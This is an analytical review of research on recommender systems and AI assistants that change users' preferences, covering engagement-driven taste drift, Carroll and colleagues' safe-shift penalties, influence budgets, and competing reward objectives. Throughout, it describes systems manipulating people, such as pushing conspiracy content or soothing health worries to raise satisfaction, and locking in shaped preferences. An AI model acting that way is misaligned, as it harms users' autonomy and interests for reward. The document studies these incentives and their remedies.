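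Under this rule, if a person sees the same item again and again, their taste ends up matching it if they liked it at all at first, and exactly opposite to it if they disliked it. With η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.2 grows to 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. The system can then easily get high ratings by finding something the person mildly likes and repeating it. The total rating it loses by not starting with a perfect match stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. High ratings would therefore be poor evidence that a system had learned what people originally wanted. If there are fewer items than people, tastes also cluster around the items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

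They also show how to avoid this. Someone whose taste lies midway between crime dramas and comedies becomes a crime fan if a service shows them only crime dramas. If it picks between the two at random with equal odds, their effects cancel out on average and the person's taste stays close to where it was. The method requires a varied enough catalogue, an estimate of the person's original taste, and people who become less impressionable over time. Always recommending the closest item doesn't work, because the person's taste drifts towards it.

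### Narrower choices with unchanged tastes

People's choices can become more alike even if nobody's tastes change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item they haven't had before. Users know their own tastes fairly well, but they favour items near the top of the list. A user chooses the item in tenth place over the top one only if it looks more than six times as good.

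Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar and measured the pair's overlap as the number of items both had consumed, divided by the number either had consumed. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations based on users' true tastes. When they trained the recommender only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained it every round, overlap kept growing beyond the ideal, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. This happened with every method except random recommendations. Users who got less value from the system generally had more excess overlap.

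The result depends on users favouring items near the top and on the recommender treating every choice as a sign of taste. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for what users had been shown, which reduced the overlap and increased the value users got.

Noisy measurement can also narrow what people see, without any retraining. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, considers a service designed to give everyone what they like, but which observes only a noisy signal of their taste. Say 10% of viewers want documentaries and the rest want comedies. If the signal is pure noise, the best policy is to show everyone comedies. With bell-shaped noise of equal size for both groups, the share of documentaries falls steadily as the noise grows. When the standard deviation of the noise is half the distance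 between the two groups' average signals, documentaries make up about 6% of recommendations.

Uneven noise can instead over-represent a minority's content. If the signal can't distinguish the 10% who want documentaries from another 10% who want comedies, the service does equally well by showing documentaries to both groups. Haupt proves that a minority's content can reach twice the minority's share of the population this way, but no more.

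Contrary to another of Haupt's claims, symmetric noise can raise the share above 10%. Suppose the signal identifies every viewer's group correctly 95% of the time. It will correctly label 9.5% of all viewers as documentary fans and wrongly label another 4.5% as fans. Most viewers with that label do want documentaries, so the service shows documentaries to all 14%. Measurement error that affects both groups equally can therefore narrow or widen what people see, depending on the kind of error.

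### Contradictions with no chance to appear

Narrower recommendations also make people look more consistent. Take a viewer who prefers documentaries to comedies, comedies to dramas and dramas to documentaries. If the service drops dramas because they got few clicks in the first month, the only remaining choice is between documentaries and comedies. The viewer picks documentaries every time and appears perfectly consistent, because the service no longer offers the choices involving dramas that would reveal the contradiction.

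Narrowing quickly removes these opportunities, because a cycle needs at least three items. A catalogue of 100 items contains 161,700 sets of three, but the five items left in Jiang and colleagues' simulation contain only 10. If a service always pairs the same favourite with one challenger at a time, it never offers a choice between two challengers, so no cycle can appear, however inconsistent the viewer is. And if each pair appears only once, the viewer has no chance to reverse a choice.

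An auditor can check for this by counting how many chances a viewer had to contradict themselves. The viewer described earlier, who chooses in a cycle 12.7% of the time, would show no cycles in ten separate sets of three items about a quarter of the time, so finding none in ten sets is weak evidence of consistency. The service could collect better evidence by showing neglected items again, but it would probably lose clicks, so a learner that maximizes immediate clicks has no incentive to do this.

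The tastes of whole groups can similarly go unobserved. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies recommenders that fill in a large table of users' ratings by finding a small number of common patterns in the few entries they have observed. If a recommender never collects a few key ratings, it may not learn a minority's tastes at all. It will then recommend popular items to people who would prefer niche ones.

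### Users who push back

People can ignore recommendations, but the models so far give users little control over what happens to them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models a user who clicks less after noticing that their opinion has drifted. Opinions range from −1 to 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the current opinions of people they know and the recommended content. If they don't click, the average leaves out the content. Whenever the user's opinion is too far from their original one at the end of a step, they divide their chance of clicking by a fixed number.

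For a user with no social influences, suppose the weights are 0.4 on the original opinion, 0.3 on the current one and 0.3 on the content. The user starts at 0 and the service keeps recommending content at 1. A user who always clicks ends up at about 0.43. Another user halves their chance of clicking whenever their opinion is more than 0.2 from the original. Each click moves them to at least 0.3, so they halve that chance after every click. After ten clicks, it is below 0.1%, and their opinion returns to 0.

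Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that, in general, the chance of clicking falls to zero if the recommendations and the opinions of the user's contacts are far enough from the user's original opinion. Not clicking is worthwhile only for someone who cares enough about keeping that opinion, since they give up content they would have enjoyed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also assume that people remember what they used to think and drift back towards it when they stop clicking. Under the rule in Dean and Morgenstern's model, by contrast, someone who stopped watching would keep the taste they had acquired.

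People also click strategically on behalf of others. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Thirty-two said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The sample is small, and the answers don't show whether this works.

Fedorova and colleagues' theory suggests that if enough mainstream users boost a niche item, the minority's tastes become a strong enough pattern for the recommender to pick up. If they boost it too much, the recommender mistakes them for members of the minority. To test this, Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model to recommend books using data from Goodreads, a site where readers log their books. They then altered the data as if 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books had boosted ten niche titles and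 their authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who wanted those niche books, with little effect on overall accuracy.

This kind of resistance can improve recommendations while making the data a worse guide to what people want. A learner that treats clicks as a direct measure of interest will classify someone who boosts a book they don't want to read as a fan of it. It may also classify a user who stops clicking to protect their opinions as having lost interest in the subject.

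## Estimating preference shifts before deployment and penalizing them

A company has only its logs to work from, so it has to estimate how much its recommender has changed users' preferences. An estimate is most useful before a new system launches, because afterwards the change has already happened. Carroll and colleagues developed a method for making such estimates and for training recommenders to cause less change.

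An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences that a system's policy causes. In slides about this work, Carroll and colleagues use a scale of tastes that runs from dry journalism to sensationalized news. The same group of readers ends up at different points on the scale under different recommenders, so a company's choice of recommender affects what its readers come to like.

### Inferring tastes from a log of choices

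The method starts with a log of the slates people saw and the items they chose. A neural network takes one person's history and outputs a belief about their current preferences, meaning a probability for each taste they might have. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues train the network on choices instead. They use an assumed choice model to turn the belief into a forecast:

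P(item) = Σ P(item | taste, slate) × P(taste | history)

The sum runs over all possible tastes. Engineers supply the choice model, P(item | taste, slate), and the network learns P(taste | history).

Suppose comedy fans pick a comedy from a certain slate 90% of the time and news fans pick it 20% of the time. If the network assigns equal probability to a viewer with a given history being either type, it forecasts a 55% chance that the viewer picks the comedy. If viewers with that history actually pick it 76% of the time, training moves the network towards an 80% probability that such a viewer is a comedy fan, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

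The network learns how tastes tend to change after particular slates by doing this at every point in thousands of histories. Krueger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for such changes by hand, but Carroll and colleagues need to assume only how tastes lead to choices.

### Simulating a policy nobody has used

The trained network can then stand in for users of a new policy:

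1. It estimates a person's current tastes from their real history.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The software draws a choice at random from the network's forecast.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history, as if they had really happened, and starts again.

Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of the person's tastes at each future step.

The people in the log had already used the old recommender, so these simulations start from tastes that it helped to form. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a person's initial tastes from their later choices. A further network uses that estimate to predict how the tastes would have developed if a different policy had been in place from the first day. The method loses some information because it recovers the person's initial tastes but not the rest of their state of mind, such as what they expected to see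 next. In tests, these predictions were somewhat less accurate than the forward ones.

### Safe shifts

A forecast that tastes will change doesn't show that the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They name some changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and flag any policy that takes people far from them. They propose two:

- No shift at all, so that the person keeps their initial preferences.
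- The natural preference shift, meaning the change that would have happened without the system.

Ideally, the natural shift would be how a person's tastes develop when they can see and take in everything available and choose freely. Nobody can do this, so Carroll and colleagues approximate the natural shift with a recommender that picks content at random.

They measure the distance between the shift under a policy and a safe shift like this:

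D(u, v) = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·v_t]

Here x_t is the item the person chooses at step t under the policy, u_t is their preferences at that step, and v_t is what their preferences would have been under the safe shift. All three are vectors, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, and x_t·u_t is how much the person values the item, which Carroll and colleagues also use to measure engagement. E is an average over chance, and Σ is a sum over the steps. The distance is large if people choose items that they value under the policy but wouldn't have valued under the safe shift.

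### The penalized objective

An ordinary long-horizon recommender maximizes total engagement, Σ E[x_t·u_t]. The penalized version subtracts the two distances:

Σ E[x_t·u_t] − ν₁ D(u, u_0) − ν₂ D(u, n)

where u_0 is the person's initial preferences, n is their natural preference shift, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. (The published pseudocode adds the distance instead. This looks like a misprint, since it would reward the system for moving people.)

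Each distance contains the engagement term again, so we can collect terms. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ gives an equivalent objective:

Σ E[x_t·u_t + w₁ x_t·u_0 + w₂ x_t·n_t]

The weights w₁ and w₂ are ν₁ and ν₂ after the division. The system now scores every chosen item by the person's current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to 1/3.

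In their experiments, every arrow has length 1 and points in some direction on a circle, so an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the taste. Suppose a viewer's taste started at 130°, a recommender has moved it to 270°, and a random feed would have moved it to 80°. An item at 270° is worth 1 by their current taste, −0.77 by their initial taste and −0.98 by their natural taste, for a total of −0.75. An item at 130° is worth −0.77, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 0.88. The penalized system therefore ranks the item at 130° higher, even though the viewer now dislikes it. The system scores much higher if it never moves the viewer's taste, because an item at 130° then totals 2.64.

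Path-specific objectives also score recommendations by the tastes people would have had under some default, but they leave out current tastes.

### A circle of tastes

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they could check estimated preferences against true ones. The users' preferences start around 130° on a circle, with a standard deviation of 20°, and the available content is spread evenly around the circle. At each step, users must choose an item from the slate. Their choices follow a version of the logit formula in which items that are more common in the slate are more likely to be chosen.

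How regularly users choose depends on their tastes. The regularity parameter b has a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. With an evenly mixed feed, a user with tastes at 80° gets an average value of about 0.45 per choice, and a user at 270° gets about 0.86.

Carroll and colleagues adapted their rule for how tastes change from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. Under this rule, users tend to adopt tastes that they expect to be easy to satisfy, while giving most of the weight to what they already like. They base their expectations on the current slate but exaggerate its imbalances. If one kind of content is twice as common as another today, they expect it to be eight times as common in the future.

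This world has Russell's incentive built into it, since a system can earn more by shifting people's preferences so that their choices become more predictable. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and that real settings may differ.

### Results when the users are fully known

Carroll and colleagues first trained and evaluated recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users work. The table gives average totals per user:

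| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by gathering users' tastes in one region of the circle, far from where they started. Judged by their original tastes, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. With a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way.

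The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, leaving the penalized system below even the ordinary myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

The penalized system was trained to maximize this sum, so a value of 16.05 shows that the training worked. It is evidence that users are better off only if one already accepts the two safe shifts as standards.

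The table also shows that D can be negative, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. For the penalized long-horizon system, the distance from initial tastes is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. This is because people's tastes still drifted, and the items they chose suited their old tastes better than their new ones, which counts as a success under the formula.

### Results with a learned model of the users

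A real company wouldn't know how its users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a network that learned only from slates and choices. They generated 10,000 sequences of ten choices each and used 7,500 of them for training. In this table, the true sum comes from the simulated users themselves and the estimated sum from the learned model:

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
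|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalized | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The bottom row is encouraging because a recommender trained with the penalty entirely inside the learned model did nearly as well with the true users as one trained on them directly. Both penalized systems also scored higher than both unpenalized ones under the learned model. Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the order of the policies. This is true between each penalized system and its unpenalized counterpart, but the two penalized systems swap places.

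The estimates were least accurate for the systems that were most important to detect. For the unpenalized system trained on the true users, the true distance from the natural shift was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, but the learned model estimated it at 3.53. An auditor who relied on the model would have seen about 40% of the distance. This is probably because the training data contained no recommender that pushed people steadily in one direction. A new policy that shifts people's preferences a long way therefore leads to preferences for which the model had little training data.

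Carroll and colleagues also report that the model predicted the natural shift well despite having no data from the random recommender. This test was easier than it sounds, because in half of the sequences each slate had an 80% chance of being exactly what the random recommender would show. By chance, about 11% of those sequences, or one in twenty overall, would consist entirely of such slates.

### When the choice model is wrong

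The method for detecting changes in preferences is itself a preference learner, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on its choice model. To test this, Carroll and colleagues gave it a wrong curve for how b varies around the circle. The method still estimated tastes almost as well as one with full knowledge of the users. Larger errors in the curve worsened both these estimates and the method's forecasts of choices. Engineers can't check estimates of tastes against real data, but they can check forecasts of choices, so they could try several choice models and keep the one that forecasts best.

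However, the test covers a fairly harmless kind of mistake, because the formula was still the logit and only its numbers were wrong. With an evenly mixed feed, a person's choices centre on their taste whatever b is, so a wrong b mostly affects the predicted spread of choices. Tastes in this world also have a direction but no strength, so the method can't interpret more regular choices as a stronger preference, as a learner with a constant b did in the earlier video service example.

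A wrong assumption about why people click could do more damage. Suppose a viewer likes news and comedy equally, but being at the top of the page adds 1 to an item's value in the logit formula. When the service moves news from below comedy to above it, the share of clicks on news rises from 27% to 73%. Fitting a choice model that ignores position would give a mild dislike of news before the move and a mild liking after it, which would look like an induced shift even though the viewer's tastes haven't changed.

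The opposite error is to miss a real shift. Suppose position has no effect, but the viewer went from disliking news to liking it while the service was moving it up the page. A choice model that assigns position a value of 1 will attribute all the extra clicks to position and show no change in preference. Both models fit the clicks perfectly, so forecast accuracy can't show which is right. To find out, the service would have to vary the position independently of everything else, for example by sometimes putting news back at the bottom.

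Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can lead to the same choices. They didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments, where their assumptions about the shape of the beliefs suited the simulated users. If it causes errors in the estimates for real users, those errors enter the training objective. A recommender trained to reduce the estimated distance isn't penalized for shifts that the estimate misses, and it will lose engagement by avoiding shifts that aren't real.

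Engineers could avoid the choice model by predicting and penalizing changes in behaviour instead. But they could not then tell a viewer whose tastes have changed from one who is looking at a different page.

### Is a random feed natural?

A random feed still influences people, in ways that depend on the catalogue. If 60% of a service's videos are comedies, the "natural" shift is how people's preferences change when 60% of what they see is comedy. The company could change this standard by buying different videos. On a platform where users upload the content, the catalogue also reflects what earlier recommenders rewarded.

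A random feed's effect on people also depends on their psychology. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned several well-known psychological effects into equations in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. In their version, each item moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards it, so a random feed pulls everyone towards the average item. If the fraction is 2%, only 13% of the original difference between two viewers remains after 100 items. The penalty would count against a recommender that helped them keep their separate tastes, because it would produce a shift far from the natural one.

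Another effect, hedonic adaptation, is people's tendency to return to a baseline level of enjoyment. If this dominates, tastes recover whatever the recommender shows, and there is little lasting change to penalize. Experiments support both effects. Curmei and colleagues cite one in which people rated the shape of a product about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for each extra time they saw it. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues say their equations need testing on real data before use in a real system.

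In principle, the method could learn from data which of these effects applies. But it would need data from people who had used a random feed for a long time, and most real users would quit such a service, which the simulated users couldn't do.

### Welcome changes

Suppose a recommender shows someone a chess video and they take up the game with delight. Chess videos now score 0.9 by their current tastes, 0.1 by their initial tastes and 0.1 by their predicted natural tastes, a total of 1.1. Comedies score 0.5 by their current tastes and 0.6 by each of the other two, a total of 1.7, so the penalized system will keep recommending comedies.

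The same can happen if they learned chess from a friend. The predicted natural shift depends on their estimated initial tastes and on how other users' tastes usually develop, so it can't reflect the friend's influence.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless policies. They also say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people the same, so they combine several standards and keep some weight on current tastes. Giving the safe shifts more weight increases protection against manipulation but also resistance to growth. Estimating the shift can't determine how to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences.

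### Other penalties and bounds

Dean and Morgenstern try to keep tastes in place by recommending a random mix of items, and they proved a bound on how far this method's total score falls short of a perfect score for unchanged tastes. If the mix can match a person's original taste exactly, the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of time. If the match is imperfect, the bound includes an extra term that grows steadily. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, who learn the rule by which tastes change, they assume it is known. They need this assumption partly because every rating they use to infer the original taste follows a recommendation that has already changed the person's taste.

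A penalty can also target a particular harm rather than any change in preferences. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that never recommends harmful content, but whose users may find it elsewhere when they reject the platform's recommendations. If a user clicks on something in slate A 70% of the time and in slate B 60% of the time, and 10% of what they pick elsewhere is harmful, the chance of harm is 3% with A and 4% with B. Because the slate that gets more clicks is also safer, penalizing harm doesn't change which slate the system recommends, however large the penalty.

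This changes if recommendations affect tastes. If a steady supply of A makes the user like similar but harmful material, so that 30% of their picks elsewhere are harmful, the chance of harm rises to 9%. A large enough penalty now favours B, but only if the system accounts for the change in tastes. Chee and colleagues proved that a standard optimization method can perform arbitrarily badly on this problem. They developed a better one and tested it on simulated users based on real film ratings, where it performed up to 77% better than the alternatives.

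Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose an audit that doesn't require estimating preferences. They compare a platform's feed with a baseline feed, such as a chronological list of posts from the accounts a user follows. An auditor requests both feeds for an invented user, fits a statistical model to each, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They argue that if it isn't, the two feeds should lead people to similar decisions.

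Suppose 20 of the 50 posts in the baseline feed are political. If we treat posts as independent draws and apply the test at the usual 5% level, a platform's feed with 30 political posts fails and one with 25 passes. But the audit tests each feed separately, so a platform could pass every day while showing five extra political posts a day, or more than 1,800 a year. The platform may also have influenced the baseline if it suggested which accounts to follow.

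### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a hard limit instead of a penalty. They call it bounded influence and apply it to AI systems in general. At each step t, they measure

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t] under π, E[θ_t] under π₀)

where θ_t is the person's preferences, π is the system's policy, π₀ is a baseline policy and d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the total of Δ(t) over all steps is no more than a budget B, and Δ(t) never exceeds a cap δ. With a penalty, enough extra engagement can make up for any shift. With a limit, it can't.

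The baseline can vary with the setting. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, since students are supposed to change. They leave the choice of baseline, distance, budget and cap to future work and report no experiments.

The formula has some consequences that may be unwanted. The cap limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any moment, although the paper describes it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.1, a system may shift someone's preferences by 0.1 overnight but not by 0.2 over ten years. The difference at each step counts against the budget, so a permanent shift of 0.01 uses up a budget of 5 after 500 steps. And because the formula compares average preferences, a policy that is equally likely to push a person far to the left or far to the right could have a Δ of zero. Averaging the distances, rather than measuring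 the distance between averages, would fix this.

Users can also set their own limit on drift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who each tolerate a certain amount of drift and reduce their clicking only as much as needed to stay within that limit, so they can keep using the platform.

### Data from real platforms

No one appears to have published an application of Carroll and colleagues' method, or of an influence budget, to data from a real platform, though studies of such platforms have measured parts of the problem.

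*MEMOIR* (2026) tracks how individual Amazon reviewers change over time, using the categories they buy from, their average ratings and the share of products that are new to them. It does this to rank products better, and it doesn't separate changes that Amazon's recommendations caused from those that would have happened anyway.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) isolates the recommender's effect. Bots first watch the same videos as a real user. Some then continue to copy the user, while others follow YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The gap between them shows how much of the partisanship in the user's viewing comes from the user's own choices. Because bots have no preferences, this method can measure the recommender's effect on which videos get watched but not any shift in preferences.

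*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform, where a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use increased it by 14.75%. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. According to Luo, the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from this and changed what it showed. A forecast that treats the new policy as fixed would miss such an effect, because a deployed recommender keeps retraining on the behaviour it causes.

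*KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset, provides some of the necessary data. It includes videos shown to people at random, which could help researchers test choice models. A company could go further by forecasting how people will behave under a new policy and then trying the policy on a small group. If the forecasts were wrong, the company would have little reason to trust the model's estimates of people's tastes.

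## Whose preferences should judge a change of preferences

Any penalty on preference shifts has to use the preferences of some version of the person as its standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of choosing which version's preferences count and find a fault in each.

In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose engineers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but when she made her first request, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

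### Decisions that change the judge

Reinforcement learning usually treats a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead to new states, and a single reward function that scores each step. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they would score a step, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change θ as well as the outside state s, according to the probabilities

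T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the states at the next step. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can have several scores. A person can also score events that they will experience only after they have changed, as Alice did when she ruled out her own later requests.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose recommender can either push conspiracy theories at him or do nothing. A push turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and if the system does nothing he has his original views at the next step. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions like this:

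| | Push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

The best policy is never to push if we judge by the original Bob's scores, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, and always to push if we judge by the conspiracy theorist's scores.

A recommender that counts clicks effectively scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time. The first push scores −100, because Bob still has his original views, and each later push scores 100. Over two steps, pushing totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, pushing totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30. Pushing therefore scores higher whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

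If the system instead uses Bob's initial preferences, three pushes score −300, so it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his preferences, three pushes score 300 and doing nothing scores −300, so the system will keep pushing. If Bob recovers his original views, it will push him back towards conspiracy theories, whatever he now wants. Retraining may not help, because Bob will repeat that he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a particular risk for a recommender that learns its users' "initial" tastes after an earlier recommender has shaped them.

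Most people would trust the original Bob, but many would trust the changed Diana in a parallel example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. If it does, she will feel energized, be glad of the nudge, and want it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, so a formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can't favor the original Bob without also favoring the tired Diana.

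Even if Bob truly hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist and gave it a far worse score than −100, that wouldn't settle the disagreement. The conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two versions of Bob could keep changing their scores forever to outweigh each other's.

### The reluctant poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score it at −10 per step.

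A system that goes by Derek's initial preferences will make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. It gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of the life that his initial preferences favour. Because his later preferences don't count, the system would act the same way even if he later scored that life at −1,000.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues call the reward function at each moment "real-time". Their eight objectives differ mainly in which reward function scores each step:

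| Objective | What it maximizes | Intuition | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total score, with each step judged by the person as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays the system to turn people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Total score, with every step judged by the person as they are at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so pushing Bob pays even over a single step |
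| Initial reward | Total score, with every step judged by the person as they were at the start | If changed preferences don't count, the system has no reason to change them | Locks in a bad starting point, and can still change people, as with Derek |
| Natural-shift reward | Total score, judged by the preferences the person would have had without the system | People develop anyway, and the system should respect that | Can't help people improve on that path, and still makes Derek a poet |
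| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have without the system | With influence ruled out, real-time scores are safe to use | Often leaves little except inaction, and rules out welcome influence |
| Myopic reward | The score of the current step only | A system that ignores the future won't invest in changing people | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
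| Privileged reward | Total score, judged by one reward function that the designers consider correct | If one standard is right, use it | Designers have to pick the standard, and serving it can move people away from it |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single total; it picks an efficient policy that no possible version of the person rates below inaction | The system should leave nobody worse off by their own standards | Often permits only inaction |

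Real-time reward can even favour a course of action that both versions of a person reject. Suppose that Bob's original version scores doing nothing at 5 and a push at 0, while his changed version scores them at 25 and 20, so both would rather the system did nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing totals 50, but nine pushes followed by a step of inaction total 185, because the changed Bob gives higher scores to everything. A defender of real-time reward could say that the changed Bob is happier and that the system has done him a favour. This is convincing only if the two versions' scores measure the same thing on the same scale, which is hard to establish for one person at two times.

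The final-reward objective gives an equally odd result for Derek. The best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop. His old ambition then returns, so he ends up approving of all the poetry he hated writing.

The privileged reward approach includes proposals to serve what people would want under ideal conditions, such as coherent extrapolated volition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even a well-informed person's preferences can change, through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience. Giving people the information they lack would correct mistakes, but it wouldn't determine whether to serve their preferences from before such a change or after it.

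### Better than inaction by every standard

The last objective in the table doesn't try to pick the right version of the person. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the reward function R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose an efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

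This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

The objective works less well when the versions of a person disagree. Each push lowers the original Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so he blocks every policy that includes one. The tired Diana also blocks every nudge, so she stays on the sofa. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline, and the objective selects it in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate.

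The fifth example is Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. His AI assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy meets the condition. But his score for the day falls from −1 to −5, because he now misses a higher target and worries more. The condition requires only that each version prefer the policy by its own fixed standard, not that Charlie be better off with the standard he ends up with.

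The condition also gives a veto to versions of a person that will never exist. Suppose a viewer wants to watch a documentary about vaccines, but different recommendations could turn them into someone who would hate it. The condition can then rule out the documentary even if the service would never make those other recommendations. The more ways a system can change people, the fewer actions the condition allows. That may be sensible caution for a very persuasive system, but it would leave the system almost useless.

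Kanwal and Tran, who proposed the influence budget, likewise expect the condition to recommend inaction in most real situations. They argue that designers have to say which changes count as improvements. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is the alternative and that it risks permitting bad influence. What inaction means is also unclear for a recommender, because it always has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

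### Longer and shorter horizons

A longer horizon gives a system more opportunities to influence people. If changing someone's mind takes 20 steps, a system that trains on 10-step episodes can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also makes influence more worthwhile, since the system has more time to recover what it lost while making the change.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their theorem covers finite problems without chance, in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after switching to the second. Suppose that the average score per step after the switch, judged by the new reward function, can exceed the best average without the switch, judged by the old one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every best policy causes the switch. The one-off cost of the change stays fixed while the advantage grows with every step.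 If a switch costs 1,000 and then raises the average score from 5 to 5.1, it pays after 10,000 steps. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar.)

The theorem applies to good influence as well as bad. A language course that bores its students for a month and then gives them years of enjoyable reading meets the same condition. The theorem also describes the best policy, which a real system may never find.

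Shortening the horizon isn't a reliable remedy, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Suppose a trusting user scores clickbait at 3 and ordinary news at 2. After one piece of clickbait, the user becomes permanently disillusioned and scores clickbait at 0 and news at 1. A myopic system shows the clickbait because 3 is more than 2. Over ten steps, however, starting with clickbait yields at most 12, while nine news items followed by clickbait yield 21. A system that plans ten steps ahead therefore saves the clickbait for the last step, where it can't lower any later scores in the plan. If the system makes a new ten-step plan after every recommendation, it never reaches the last step and always shows news.

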